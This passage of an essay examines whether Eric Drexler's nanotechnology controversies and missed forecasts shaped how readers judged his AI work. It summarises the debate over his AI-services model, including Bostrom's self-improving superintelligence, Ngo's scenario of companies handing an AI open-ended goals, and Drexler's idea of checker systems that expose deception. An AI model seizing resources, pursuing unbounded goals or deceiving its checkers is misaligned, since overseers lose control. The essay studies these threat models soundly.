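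Some early readers valued Drexler more for his foresight than for his chemistry. *Engines of Creation, Doubleday, New York, 1986* is a review of the book published by Foresight International, an Australian futures-studies site with no part in the dispute. The reviewer admitted that it was tempting to dismiss the book as "technophilic fantasy" but decided against it, partly because Drexler had devoted a chapter to the dangers. The reviewer also approved of his argument that since society cannot slow technical change, it must get better at looking ahead.

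Foresight and Drexler have since parted, but the institute's community still admires him. In an online question-and-answer session, someone speaking for the community said that he had presented at the institute's recent workshops and that members were still excited about his work. The answer listed Comprehensive AI Services first among that work and molecular nanotechnology last.

In another forum discussion, one participant could think of nobody in history who had been "95% of Eric Drexler", meaning someone who would have produced nearly the same ideas and institutions if he had not. A second participant had reached a similar conclusion while researching a history of existential risk. This participant had assumed that Drexler was building on Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture about arranging atoms, but then learned that Drexler had begun his research in 1977 and found the lecture only while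 looking for references for his 1981 paper. This makes a good case for Drexler's originality but has no bearing on whether he was right.

### Four biographies

Among organisations that introduce Drexler to readers interested in AI, Effective Altruism, the website of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, gives the most space to his nanotechnology career. After his job title at FHI, its page *Eric Drexler* calls him "best known as a pioneering nanotechnology researcher". It credits his 1981 paper with establishing the fundamental principles of atomically precise manufacturing and cites *Nanosystems* as the deeper analysis. It then mentions AI as his current research, without naming a publication. The page still places him at FHI, which closed in 2024, so it reflects an earlier stage of his career.

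Two research organisations that study the effects of advanced AI have shorter profiles of him. *Eric Drexler*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is a single sentence that starts with his former post at FHI and ends with his current work on "prospects in AI and molecular nanotechnology". It presents nanotechnology as a subject he works on rather than an achievement. Forethought's *Eric Drexler* begins with RAND Europe and AI, moves to FHI, and ends by describing him as well known for "foundational work" on atomically precise manufacturing. His nanotechnology work is the only accomplishment on the page.

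Drexler begins the biography on his newsletter with RAND Europe and his 2019 report, which he says has contributed to current approaches to developing and governing AI. In the second paragraph, he describes his earlier career as the source of his "systems-level approach", citing the 1981 paper, his MIT doctorate, *Nanosystems*, and the technology roadmap he led for Battelle with support from US national laboratories. The biography does not use the word "nanotechnology" or mention *Engines of Creation*, although a list of his books follows it. He has chosen the parts of his first career that look most like conventional science and engineering.

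All four biographies mention Drexler's nanotechnology work, and three present it as an achievement, so their writers evidently did not think it would embarrass him in front of readers interested in AI. But such biographies are meant to make their subjects look good, and the subjects often supply the text. Drexler's hosts were comfortable printing this history, but the biographies don't show what readers made of it.

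They also omit most of what would make him an early authority on AI. None mentions the 1986 warnings, the conversations with Minsky or the founding of Foresight, and none mentions Smalley or grey goo. A newcomer who read all four would learn that Drexler was a pioneer of nanotechnology who now studies AI, but not that he has been writing about AI for as long as about nanotechnology.

### Hall's account of the rejection

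The biographies leave out the controversies, but the controversies can also help Drexler with readers who believe that institutions shut out a sound idea. J. Storrs Hall argues in *Where Is My Flying Car?* that this happened to molecular manufacturing.

Hall thinks the loss was enormous. *Nanotechnology's spring* (Works in Progress, 2022) reports that he and Robert Freitas each estimated that mature nanotechnology could rebuild every building, factory, road and vehicle in the United States in a week. The magazine valued that stock at roughly $80 trillion, so rebuilding it every week would mean output of about $4 quadrillion a year, some 160 times the country's GDP.

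Hall explains the failure with what he calls the Machiavelli Effect. Machiavelli wrote that an innovator makes enemies of everyone who did well under the old arrangements, while those who might do well under the new ones defend him only half-heartedly. Hall attributes the effect to people fearing what is new and protecting what they have. *How To Get the Future We Were Promised*, Thierer's favourable review of the book, quotes him as saying that it "has nothing to do with any conspiracy". Hall adds that centralised government funding makes the effect worse, because a small group can then gain control of a whole field.

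Hall's explanation is milder than the sabotage story that spread on AI forums, because it does not require anyone to have planned to ruin a rival field's reputation. The sabotage story came from *Your Book Review*, an anonymous reader's essay on Hall's book.

Hall knew the field well and was close to the events, but he belonged to the side that lost. He had moderated an internet newsgroup on nanotechnology for ten years and co-founded Nanorex, which made software for designing molecular machines. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. J. Storrs “Josh” Hall* records that he won Foresight's communications prize in 2006 and contrasts "real nanotechnology" with films and powders that others had "re-branded".

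Other evidence supports part of his account. Works in Progress found an early planning document for the National Nanotechnology Initiative that described the essence of the field as working "atom by atom" to create large structures. The programme then adopted the much broader definition based on size. The historian Patrick McCray, who was not promoting molecular machines himself, also describes Drexler's exclusion. According to *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*, a Times Higher Education review of his book, Drexler was "gradually frozen out" of the well-funded American programmes.

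A reader who accepts all this may reasonably stop counting the scientists' rejection against Drexler, since they had reasons to reject him that had nothing to do with chemistry. But the reader can easily go further and count the rejection in his favour, taking the opposition as a sign that his idea threatened someone and his persistence as courage. Such a reader would then come to Drexler's writing on AI believing that experts had already wronged him once.

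### What rejection can prove

Rejection is evidence for an idea only if institutions reject sound ideas more often than unsound ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 radical proposals are sound, and that cautious institutions reject 5 of those 10 and 81 of the other 90. Of the 86 rejected proposals, 5 are sound, or about 6 per cent, down from 10 per cent. If the institutions were so biased that they rejected nine-tenths of all proposals, sound or not, the share would stay at 10 per cent, and rejection would not be evidence either way.

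Hall's other examples have the same problem. Thierer reports that Hall also blames an entrenched old guard for holding back cold fusion. Cold fusion is the claim, made famous in 1989, that nuclear fusion can take place at room temperature in a tabletop device. Most laboratories that tried could not reproduce it. If the Machiavelli Effect accounts for the rejection of both cold fusion and molecular manufacturing, it can't help anyone decide which of them works. Hall also cites a 1974 lecture in which Isaac Asimov said that people had bitterly resisted every significant technological change. But a list of significant changes includes only the ideas that succeeded and leaves out the many bad ideas that people also resisted.

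Exclusion does not fully explain the lack of progress either. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a lack of government funding holding back molecular nanotechnology* suggests that money was not the whole problem. After the National Research Council asked for experiments in 2006, leading proponents such as Ralph Merkle and Freitas kept publishing very long theoretical calculations. This criticism is partly unfair, because experiments cost more than calculations. But even Works in Progress, which argues for much more funding, acknowledges that the technology may have hidden limits. Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but successful aeroplanes work on different principles, and living cells may be an equally imperfect guide to molecular factories.

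Even if the scientists were entirely wrong about nanotechnology, that would vindicate Drexler only on chemistry and engineering, and his claims about AI would need separate support. There is also little sign that Hall's story has brought readers to Drexler's work on AI. Thierer doesn't mention Drexler, and *Your Book Review* names him only as the person who popularised nanotechnology.

### Admiration without deference

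The fullest recommendation of Drexler's AI writing comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who also worked at FHI. He had been reading Drexler on AI for more than a decade when he wrote the post *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, around the beginning of 2026. He says that Drexler, more than anyone else he knows, taps into "a deep vision for how the future of technology may work", and that other people's views can feel hollow afterwards. He compares this with learning enough economics to notice that the worlds in many science fiction stories make no sense.

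Cotton-Barratt most values Drexler's refusal to think of AI as a kind of person. Every intelligence people have met evolved, and creatures that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so people expect any intelligent machine to want to survive. Drexler argues that AI comes from a different process and need not have such drives, so very capable systems could transform the world without a single powerful agent in charge. Cotton-Barratt also credits him with mapping how the technology might develop, and with looking for ways to change the strategic situation so that powerful people would pursue good outcomes out of self-interest.

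Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that Drexler's writing is abstract and dense, challenges the concepts readers arrive with, and avoids some important questions. It contains little about what happens when people do want agents, how far economic power will become concentrated, or how a world full of capable AI might go badly wrong. He warns that readers may stop paying attention, or may mistake an argument for a simpler claim that is obviously false. He suggests reading a whole article before going back to particular paragraphs, and then trying to reinvent the ideas, as a mathematician masters a proof by learning to rederive it. His own article *Decomposing Agency* came out of that kind of work, though he also had the advantage of talking to Drexler.

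Other readers agreed. One had recommended Drexler's work the night before to someone trying to control AI by breaking tasks into parts, and said that a recent article of his had changed their views on existential risk from AI more than anything since ChatGPT. These readers praised particular ideas and did not rely on Drexler's past.

Two comments did appeal to Drexler's history. A subscriber to Cotton-Barratt's newsletter wrote that Drexler had got AI "as close to right as anyone so far" and had been thinking about it before it became so contentious. A forum commenter credited him with predicting in 1986 that a global hypertext system would exist within a decade, which "hardly anyone" then imagined. The World Wide Web arrived within that time, although Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", had been working towards such a system since the 1960s. A correct prediction that anyone can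 check could justify trust, but one success is a small sample, and a critic in the same discussion had brought up forecasts that failed.

Cotton-Barratt replied to that critic that he was not suggesting that anyone defer to Drexler. He thought reading Drexler could be a good use of time for people who wanted to develop their own thinking, and that they could test this for themselves. The critic answered that singling out one author in this way already gives him special standing. This objection has some merit, since people rarely reread a difficult article several times, or assume that its critics have missed the point, unless they already respect the writer. Readers might have been less patient with the same prose from an unknown author.

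But nothing in the post suggests that the respect came from nanotechnology. Cotton-Barratt doesn't mention *Engines of Creation*, Minsky, Foresight or the dispute with Smalley. He worked at the same institute as Drexler and could draw on years of conversation and reading, so he had little need to rely on a reputation from the 1980s.

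## The view that readers judged the AI work on its arguments

Most people who reviewed Drexler's 2019 report paid little attention to his past. They argued about whether very capable AI would be one agent, meaning a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, or many systems that each do a particular job. If these reviewers are typical, readers judged the report on that question, and the nanotechnology controversies had little effect on its reception.

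The report was partly a reply to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom described a machine that becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself. Each improvement helps it make the next, until it is far cleverer than people and has a goal that may conflict with theirs. Drexler agreed that such a machine would be dangerous, but he argued that people could get the benefits of superintelligence without building it.

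### Improvement without a self-improving machine

Drexler started from how people already develop AI. They divide the work into tasks, such as devising training methods, writing tests, searching for better network designs and designing chips. Anyone who expects AI to automate every human task must expect it to automate these too, and automating each one speeds up the others. A program that finds better network designs, for example, helps engineers build better tools, including a better program for finding designs. Progress could become extremely fast without any single system rewriting itself.

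None of these tasks requires a machine that can do everything. Drexler thought this process could produce a self-transforming agent, which would be dangerous, but he did not think the process needed one. He called the services "comprehensive" because one of them develops new services. When someone wants a job done and no suitable service exists, the development service makes one, so the whole collection can be general even if every service in it is specialised.

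The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah published a summary of the report within days of its release. Shah (2019) defines a service as something that produces a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time.

Drexler also distinguished learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. The two usually go together in humans, but an expert who took a drug that blocked new memories could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed copy that no longer learns. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, rewards shape its behaviour during training, but the program doesn't need them afterwards.

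Self-driving cars show how a technology can improve while each machine stays fixed. Suppose learning to drive safely takes a million hours on the road. One car would have to drive continuously for 114 years, but a fleet of a thousand could collect the same experience in six weeks. The manufacturer can then train a new version on the combined data, test it, and send it to every car.

Whether a system is fixed matters for safety because engineers can test a fixed system before release and know that it will not change afterwards. Shah thought this argument missed the cases that worried people most, in which a system keeps learning or planning while in use. A program with its own memory might carry out a long plan even after its developers had stopped training it.

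### A superintelligent translator

Drexler's main example of a safe service was a translation system. A perfect translator would need to know a great deal about chemistry, history, sport and human motives, because no one can reliably translate a text they do not understand. It might know far more than any person, but its job would still be only to translate text from one language into another.

A translation system would gain nothing from acquiring money or power, since neither would help it translate a sentence. Developers would also want it to be fast and cheap to run, so they would train it not to waste computation on anything else. Drexler wrote that similarly optimised parts of an AI development system would "have no spare time to daydream about world domination".

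Real translation systems already had some of these features. Google had trained one system, with 278 million parameters, to translate 12 language pairs almost as well as the best systems built for a single pair. When researchers gave a similar system sentences with the same meaning in different languages, its internal representations of them were close together. The system seemed to have learned something about meaning that did not depend on the language, though its only goal was to produce the next translation.

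Drexler used the example of a translator against Bostrom's argument that machines with very different goals would all have reason to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Marvin Minsky had made a similar point to him around 1990, saying that a machine told to play the best possible chess might turn everything it could reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler replied that this reasoning applies to goals about the future, and that a translator's goal does not extend past the current text, however intelligent the translator is.

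The argument works well for translation, which is an unusually self-contained job. Running a company, by contrast, takes years and requires continually responding to what other people do. Drexler called it an open question how many tasks would resemble translation. He also warned that AI could be enormously dangerous if autonomous corporations used it to pursue profit without limit.

Reviewing the report in *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) pointed to another hard case, planning a defence against nuclear attack. There are few past examples to train on, so a planner would need something like common sense, which people seem to get from knowing about many subjects. Drexler accepted that some services would need broad knowledge and the ability to learn as they went, but held that they need not be agents. Alexander was unsure whether Drexler was right.

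Drexler thought that in a world of AI services, people would probably build dangerous agents unless someone prevented it, and that the services would make those agents easier to build. He hoped that by then other services would be available to help contain them. Several systems could propose solutions to a problem while others checked for mistakes, and a deception would fail if even one checker exposed it. He worried more about what people would do with such powerful tools.

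### Whether one agent would do better

The main objection was that a single integrated agent might work better than a collection of services. Shah based this objection on the recent history of machine learning. Engineers had once divided problems such as image recognition into stages and designed each stage by hand. They then got better results by training one network to go from the raw input to the final answer. The same had happened with language and seemed to be happening with robots. Shah agreed with Drexler that services would come first, because structured systems need less computing power, but he expected a unified agent to outperform the services at most tasks once someone could build one.

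Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had discussed the model with Drexler several times. Ngo (2019) argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones would be hard to combine into anything that could compete with an agent.

Ngo doubted that difficult work divides neatly into tasks. While writing his review, he relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through reading and conversation and kept revising as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote the review. He thought an advanced AI might well have separate parts, but he expected it to work best if it learned its own way of dividing the work, which people might not be able to follow. Drexler's model requires each service to do a known job. Ngo pointed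 out that if any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would qualify, and the combination could still be dangerous.

Ngo also expected businesses to move towards agents to save time and money. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has little reason to keep the executive and might let the combined system run the business, with an open-ended aim such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

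Ngo thought, though less confidently, that safety researchers should concentrate on agents even if services came first, because agents were more likely to cause a catastrophe. Cutting a 50 per cent risk by a tenth removes more risk (5 percentage points) than cutting a 5 per cent risk by nine-tenths (4.5 points).

Readers of Drexler's drafts had already raised the objection about integrated agents, and he answered it in the report. He argued that companies and armies want particular jobs done, and that no single job requires every ability. An agent that could do everything would, in his view, have to contain the equivalent of all the separate services, so building it would hide the complexity without reducing it. He added that any breakthrough that made such an agent possible could also improve the services.

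He also doubted that end-to-end training would scale to a system that did everything. Researchers had trouble transferring skills even between similar video games, so he saw little advantage in training one network both to drive and to converse. A driving system that learned only on roads would rarely encounter a child running after a ball, which is common in playgrounds. Drexler thought the driving system would do better to draw on a separate system trained on a wider range of human behaviour.

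The playground example is a good argument for sharing knowledge between tasks, but a weaker one for keeping the systems separate. A single model trained on roads, playgrounds and much else could learn the same things. Drexler's argument was reasonable given the difficulties of 2018, but it depended on those difficulties lasting.

In comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, questioned Drexler's expectation that responsible people would have time to build strong defences with AI services before anyone built a dangerous agent. Dai asked why someone would not combine the services into an agent, or use them to design one, as soon as they became available. Shah suggested that an agent with long-term goals might need a harder conceptual breakthrough, since existing methods produced systems that planned over limited periods. Dai replied that existing methods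 were also inadequate for much of what the services would have to do. Shah eventually agreed that this was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

The blogger Peter McCluskey was more sympathetic. In *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), he considered what would happen if someone asked AI to cure cancer. An agent might carry out the whole project alone and choose a cure that people would reject, such as uploading patients' minds to computers. In Drexler's model, people would divide the project into smaller goals, with help from AI, and check each one. McCluskey guessed that this would delay a cure by hours or perhaps months, which he thought most people would accept. He was about 50 per cent confident that services and ordinary vigilance by developers would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe.

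McCluskey thought one of the weakest parts of Drexler's case was the assumption that fairly responsible organisations would develop advanced AI well before anyone else. He thought a poorly funded company might gamble on building an agent with broad goals. If developers found that they needed such systems to compete, he proposed treating that as a warning that the risk was high and that something was wrong with Drexler's model.

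The economist Robin Hanson defended Drexler against Shah, Ngo and McCluskey. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson (2019) compared the fear of one all-powerful agent with Marx's prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies. Firms grow when their activities need close coordination, but otherwise buying a service is often cheaper than providing it internally, and most economists do not expect unregulated firms to become huge. Hanson accused the critics of ignoring the lessons of business and of large software projects, which also need much internal structure. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that integration always wins, but firms have problems that a single AI model does not, such as getting thousands of employees to share what they know.

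In *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety* (2020), Tobias Baumann, who studies how to reduce future suffering, gave a brief verdict that he had written in 2017 from an early version of Drexler's work. He thought the ideas had some merit and liked how Drexler questioned basic assumptions, but found the writing more confident than the subject allowed.

These disagreements are about engineering and incentives. None of them depends on knowledge of assemblers, and no reviewer cited the failure of nanofactories to appear as evidence against AI services.

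### Foundation models

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report. Developers soon stopped building a separate system for each language task. Instead, they trained one large foundation model on a broad range of text, then adapted it to particular tasks with a little further training, called fine-tuning.

In 2023 a critic who still agreed with much of the report argued that its main weakness was leaving out foundation models. The report had led the critic to expect companies to train a new system for each task and automate the economy gradually, starting with the cheapest jobs. Foundation models change the costs. Suppose automating one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, so that fifty tasks cost $50 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the same fifty tasks cost about $1.05 trillion. Almost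 nothing is automated until someone pays for the general model, and then many tasks can be automated quickly.

This weakens Hanson's case for gradual change, because most of the cost is a single large expense. It also means that most services depend on models from a few companies, so a flaw in one model can spread to many services. But specialisation may still be worthwhile, since a small model adapted to one job is cheaper to run than a large general-purpose one.

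Some readers thought the critics were responding more to an impression of the report than to its text. Drexler had described a translator with very broad knowledge and a narrow job, so he had not assumed that every service would know only its own subject. One reader remembered him saying that the whole collection of services might fit on one floor of DeepMind's building. Both points are fair, but neither supports his doubts about training one system to do very different things.

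Drexler largely conceded this in his reassessment, *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years* (2023). He thought the abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but now a single model could translate, summarise and write code. He accepted that this significantly, but not decisively, weakened his argument about the complexity of general agents. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them.

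Drexler thought other parts of the report had become stronger. Language models had acquired broad knowledge from text without acting in the world, which supported his distinction between learning and competence. A general model also made it easier to produce specialised services. But the new systems did not fully reassure him, because a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate a dangerous agent. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than a group of systems with defined roles. One reader answered that an agent told simply to make money, with almost no supervision, would be very valuable to its owner. Ngo had made much the same argument four years earlier.

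The question of agents still arises with Drexler's recent essays. In an admiring 2026 guide to them, Cotton-Barratt writes that the essays largely avoid several subjects, including what happens when people do want agents. Drexler's standing on this question has depended much more on what developers built after 2019 than on anything that happened to nanotechnology.

### What the reviewers said about nanotechnology

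Three of the seven reviewers mentioned nanotechnology, and four did not.

| Reviewer | Mentions nanotechnology? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Shah | No | – |
| Dai, in comments on Shah's summary | No | – |
| Ngo | Yes | To explain the background to the AI model |
| McCluskey | Yes | To compare AI services with nanofactories |
| Hanson | Yes | To trace where the idea came from |
| Alexander | No | – |
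| Baumann, in the introduction to his summary | No | – |

Ngo called Drexler's background in nanotechnology "useful" context. Drexler had promoted atomically precise manufacturing instead of self-replicating machines, and Ngo saw a clear parallel with his preference for AI services over a self-improving superintelligence. McCluskey gave the comparison its own section, where he wrote that Drexler had taken the "self-" out of self-improvement, just as nanofactories had taken it out of self-replication. Hanson quoted this remark, so only two of the three mentions are independent. Hanson also traced the model to work on computing that Drexler and Mark Miller had published in 1988, in which separate programs have their own resources and provide services to one another.

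McCluskey also thought that most nanotechnology developers would clearly prefer nanofactories, which were safer and had few disadvantages, but that it was harder to tell whether AI developers would prefer services. Drexler had claimed in both fields that the safer design was also the more practical one. Most of his AI critics accepted that services would be safer but doubted that they would remain competitive.

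None of the three used nanotechnology to attack or recommend Drexler. McCluskey thought it had probably influenced Drexler's views, and that science fiction had probably influenced Eliezer Yudkowsky's, but added that such influences are weak evidence of who is right.

At least one reviewer let his opinion of particular thinkers affect his judgement, though the thinkers were Drexler's opponents. McCluskey wondered whether people underestimate decentralised systems, as they often underestimate markets, but doubted that this explained much because Yudkowsky and Bostrom did not seem prone to that mistake. Hanson thought it "crazy cultish" to give so much weight to two people's supposed resistance to bias.

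The silence of the other four is harder to interpret. They may have thought nanotechnology irrelevant, assumed that their readers already knew about the old quarrel, or considered it rude to bring the quarrel up in a review of new work, particularly since Shah, Dai and Alexander had all been in touch with Drexler. A reviewer can also be influenced by an author's history without mentioning it, for instance by reading a difficult passage more or less charitably.

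The sample is also small and far from random. Several of these reviews appear in the reading list of the Effective Altruism Forum entry *comprehensive ai services*, and their writers already took advanced AI seriously. The tally is fairly good evidence that people who engaged closely with the report argued about its contents, but it leaves out anyone who didn't read the 210-page report because of Drexler's reputation.

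### Other reasons for a limited reception

Some years before the review appeared, Drexler told Alexander that his AI work was getting "a mixed reception". This does not by itself show that the nanotechnology controversies harmed him, because the report had several other disadvantages that could also explain it.

*Reframing Superintelligence* was long and hard to read. Shah called it "gargantuan" and wrote his summary partly because of its length. Alexander found it less readable than Bostrom's book and complained that its claims "start sounding the same after a while", despite the detailed outline. Drexler had assembled it from online documents written between 2016 and 2018, and he apologised for having made only a modest effort to harmonise the terminology. He designed the headings and summaries to help people skim, which suited readers who wanted one topic but made the whole argument harder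 to follow. He also assumed that readers knew the jargon of deep learning and the AI safety debates of the time.

How the report was released may also have limited its influence. Drexler described the drafts as widely read, but Dai said they had circulated semi-privately and that Drexler apparently did not want their existence publicly known. Dai therefore did not cite them in three posts written partly in response to them. By the time anyone could discuss the report openly, many of the people most interested in it had already formed an opinion. It was also a technical report, not a journal article, and Oxford's online archive lists its peer review status as "Reviewed (other)", which would have counted for less with academics outside the field.

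Drexler was also arguing against the theory that most AI safety researchers then used. They had spent years studying the goals of a single powerful agent, and he said such an agent might not be central. Shah remarked that Drexler did offer arguments for his position, but in language that people in the field didn't normally use. Readers therefore had to learn new terms before they could decide whether they disagreed.

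Other readers thought Drexler's ideas were familiar. When Alexander asked whether anyone had discussed them before, people pointed him to Hanson's work on an economy of many AIs and to an older debate about "tool AI", which answers questions or performs tasks without acting as an agent. Alexander concluded that the two together more or less amounted to Drexler's thesis.

That older debate is the best evidence that the resistance did not depend on Drexler's name. One of Alexander's commenters traced the debate to at least 2012, and people who objected to Drexler's model cited essays that Yudkowsky and the writer Gwern had written before the report appeared, on why tools would tend to become agents. They would probably have given the same reply to anyone who made Drexler's case.

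## Whether missed forecasts count against arguments about what is possible

A reader of Cotton-Barratt's 2026 guide held it against Drexler that nanofactories have not been built, though none of the seven reviewers of his AI report did. The reader commented under the guide that Drexler's earlier predictions "seem to have gone very poorly" and asked why anyone should be interested in the ones he makes today. Cotton-Barratt and another reader answered that Drexler is worth reading on what future technology could look like, even if he predicted the dates badly.

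### The forecasts of 1995

The critic's evidence came from the Extropians, an online group of libertarian technological optimists active in the 1990s. In 1995, seven of them, including Drexler and Nick Szabo, gave their best estimates of when various technologies would arrive, among them indefinite lifespans and "reproducing asteroid eaters". *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) introduced a retrospective on these predictions.

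The critic placed Drexler last of the seven. Drexler had predicted that by 2026 there would be complete assemblers, uploaded minds (human minds running on computers), a way to revive people frozen after death, and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. 2026 is nearly over, and none of this has happened.

Drexler's last place among the seven forecasters matters less than the fact that his forecasts missed. When an event still hasn't happened, the forecaster who gave the latest date ranks best, whether through good reasoning or pessimism. The other six were also optimists, so Drexler's rank suggests that he was too optimistic even for an Extropian, but it doesn't show how he would compare with working scientists.

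The four missed forecasts are connected. Drexler expected assemblers to make possible the machines that would repair frozen tissue, and his hopes for brain-like computers and cheap spaceflight also depended on them, so a delay in assemblers would delay nearly everything else.

The forecast about the economy is harder to excuse, because anyone could have checked it in 1995 with simple arithmetic. The nearest star is about 4.2 light-years away. A ship that left in 1995 would have had to average more than 13 per cent of the speed of light to arrive by the end of 2026, and that would have left no time to build anything.

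### Off by a factor of two

One of Drexler's defenders pointed to his correct 1986 forecast of a global hypertext system, and added that Drexler has since almost entirely stopped predicting when technologies will arrive. Cotton-Barratt agreed that dates were never Drexler's strength. He also thought people should not conclude too much from the 1995 list, partly because Drexler must have changed in thirty years. If everything on the list happened in the next thirty years, Drexler would have been wrong only by a factor of two, which Cotton-Barratt would count as mostly a win. He thought it quite plausible that most of the list would happen by then.

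The critic promised to eat a hat if more than one of those things happened in that time. The critic's stronger objection was that Drexler had argued very persuasively about the shape of the future and had been badly wrong about it, not just about the timing, yet this did not seem to have affected his authority "in these sort of circles". Hundreds of people now discuss AI, the critic wrote, and many of them have more expertise than Drexler and have made no such errors.

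Tabarrok lists Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Wei Dai among the prominent Extropians, and thinks the group still influences effective altruism and the rationalist forums. Several people who later discussed Drexler's AI work therefore came from a community that had shared his hopes for nanotechnology. That may have made them forgiving of his missed forecasts, though they had also seen enough forecasts of this kind to know that the dates were unreliable.

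The factor-of-two defence is too generous unless its defenders say now what would count as failure. It moves the deadline to the 2050s, and someone could move it again then. A delay of a few decades also matters a great deal to anyone who plans around the date. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wrote that people under thirty could look forward, "at least tentatively", to medicine overtaking their ageing. A forum user about to turn 54 complained that nobody of that generation had seen any such thing, and that many people had bet their futures on it by arranging to have their bodies frozen. The complaint came early, since Drexler had allowed until the 2040s or 2050s for rejuvenation. But someone making that bet needs to know when the treatment will exist, not just that physics allows it.

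### Possible, built, and built on time

"Drexler was wrong" can mean that a machine he described is physically impossible, that people will never build it, or that they did not build it by the date he gave. A machine can be possible and still arrive decades late or never, so a missed date shows that the date was wrong, but not necessarily that the machine is impossible or will never be built.

Drexler's definition of exploratory engineering allows only claims about what is possible, but he did not always keep to that limit. In a 1993 prediction for *Wired*, preserved by Elon University, he wrote that around 2015 devices would shrink to molecular dimensions and a million of the day's supercomputers could fit in a pocket. He also said there that detailed studies already showed how such devices could work and how to make them.

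By 2015 a good phone could match at most a few 1993 supercomputers, so the date was badly wrong. But someone may still build molecular computers, and the studies are as sound as they were in 1993. If they contained a mistake about heat or friction, an expert could have found it before the deadline passed.

Most readers cannot check such studies, and for them a missed date is some evidence about what is possible. The strength of that evidence depends on how soon they would expect a possible machine to be built. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader in 1986 thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that assemblers are possible. If the reader gives a possible assembler only a 20 per cent chance of being built within forty years, its absence after that time lowers the chance that it is possible from 50 to 44 per cent. A reader who shared Drexler's optimism might have put the chance of its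 being built in time at 90 per cent, and the same absence would then lower the chance that it is possible to 9 per cent.

The wait should trouble Drexler's early believers more than people who always expected the work to take a century. But the believers can decide that the mistake was the 90 per cent estimate, which assumed that governments and companies would pay for the work, when hardly any did.

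Even the deadline for Drexler's forecast is open to argument. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* says that in 1986 Drexler predicted assemblers within thirty years, or by 2016, but *Engines of Creation* gives a range of "ten to fifty years", which extends to 2036.

### What laboratories can make

Experiments are better evidence of what is possible than missed forecast dates are. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) reviewed the field in August 2024 and found it still at an early stage, with its applications scattered across separate disciplines.

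They describe impressive results with DNA origami, in which a long strand of DNA folds into a shape that the designer has encoded in its sequence. Researchers have made tiny boxes, gears and rotors this way, and one small batch can contain 10^12 copies. A typical flat structure covers 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres and has about 200 places where a chemist can attach a dye, a metal or an enzyme. These places are about seven nanometres apart, so the method is much coarser than choosing the position of every atom, and it works by self-assembly rather than mechanosynthesis.

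Work with scanning probes is closer to what Drexler had in mind. Researchers have used these probes to make atomically precise wires and logic gates on hydrogen-covered silicon. These are still patterns on a surface, not the moving parts of a nanofactory.

In a 2024 review, Shvydun and colleagues call scaling up "a huge technological barrier", because every step from small to large adds places where something can fail. The National Research Council had doubted in 2006 that anyone could predict such error rates from calculations. Shvydun and colleagues also complain that writers went straight to self-replicating machines and boundless wealth and neglected the intermediate technologies, while practical work went in a completely different direction. This supports the critic's point about shape, although Drexler had proposed in 1981 to start from proteins.

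Drexler still works on design. People with professional experience in game design wrote his MSEP.one program, according to *Drexler's Nanotech Software* (2024), and he now calls the goal "generative nanotechnology". Better software may produce more convincing designs, but the missing evidence is experimental.

### Late dates in AI

AI forecasts also have a long record of missed dates. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the experts contradicted one another. They also thought there were strong theoretical reasons to expect such predictions to be poor. Armstrong was at FHI, so Drexler's future colleagues there had good reason to judge anyone's arguments, including Drexler's, separately from the dates they predicted.

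The best-known early example is the Dartmouth conference of 1956. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines it as one of five cases. The conference's organisers, who included Marvin Minsky, proposed that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. They also thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language, forming concepts and getting machines to improve themselves.

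One summer was far too short, and later deadlines also passed, including the generation that Minsky allowed in 1967. By 1990 a sceptic could have cited more than thirty years of disappointment. But anyone who concluded that no machine would ever write fluent prose or prove an important new theorem would have been wrong, since AI now does both. The early misses showed that the organisers underestimated how hard the work was, but they didn't show that it was impossible.

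AI's eventual success after missed forecasts does not show that nanotechnology will also arrive late. Inventors of perpetual-motion machines have missed deadlines for centuries and will never succeed. AI researchers also had the human brain as a working example of intelligence, while Drexler had only the ribosome, a much less direct precedent for a factory that works with diamond or metal.

Repeated misses should lower confidence that something is possible when capable people have seriously tried to do it and keep failing for a reason the original argument left out. By that standard, Philip Moriarty's trouble with diamond is stronger evidence than any number of expired forecasts, though his effort was small. If hardly anyone has tried, another year without a nanofactory is little evidence against the possibility.

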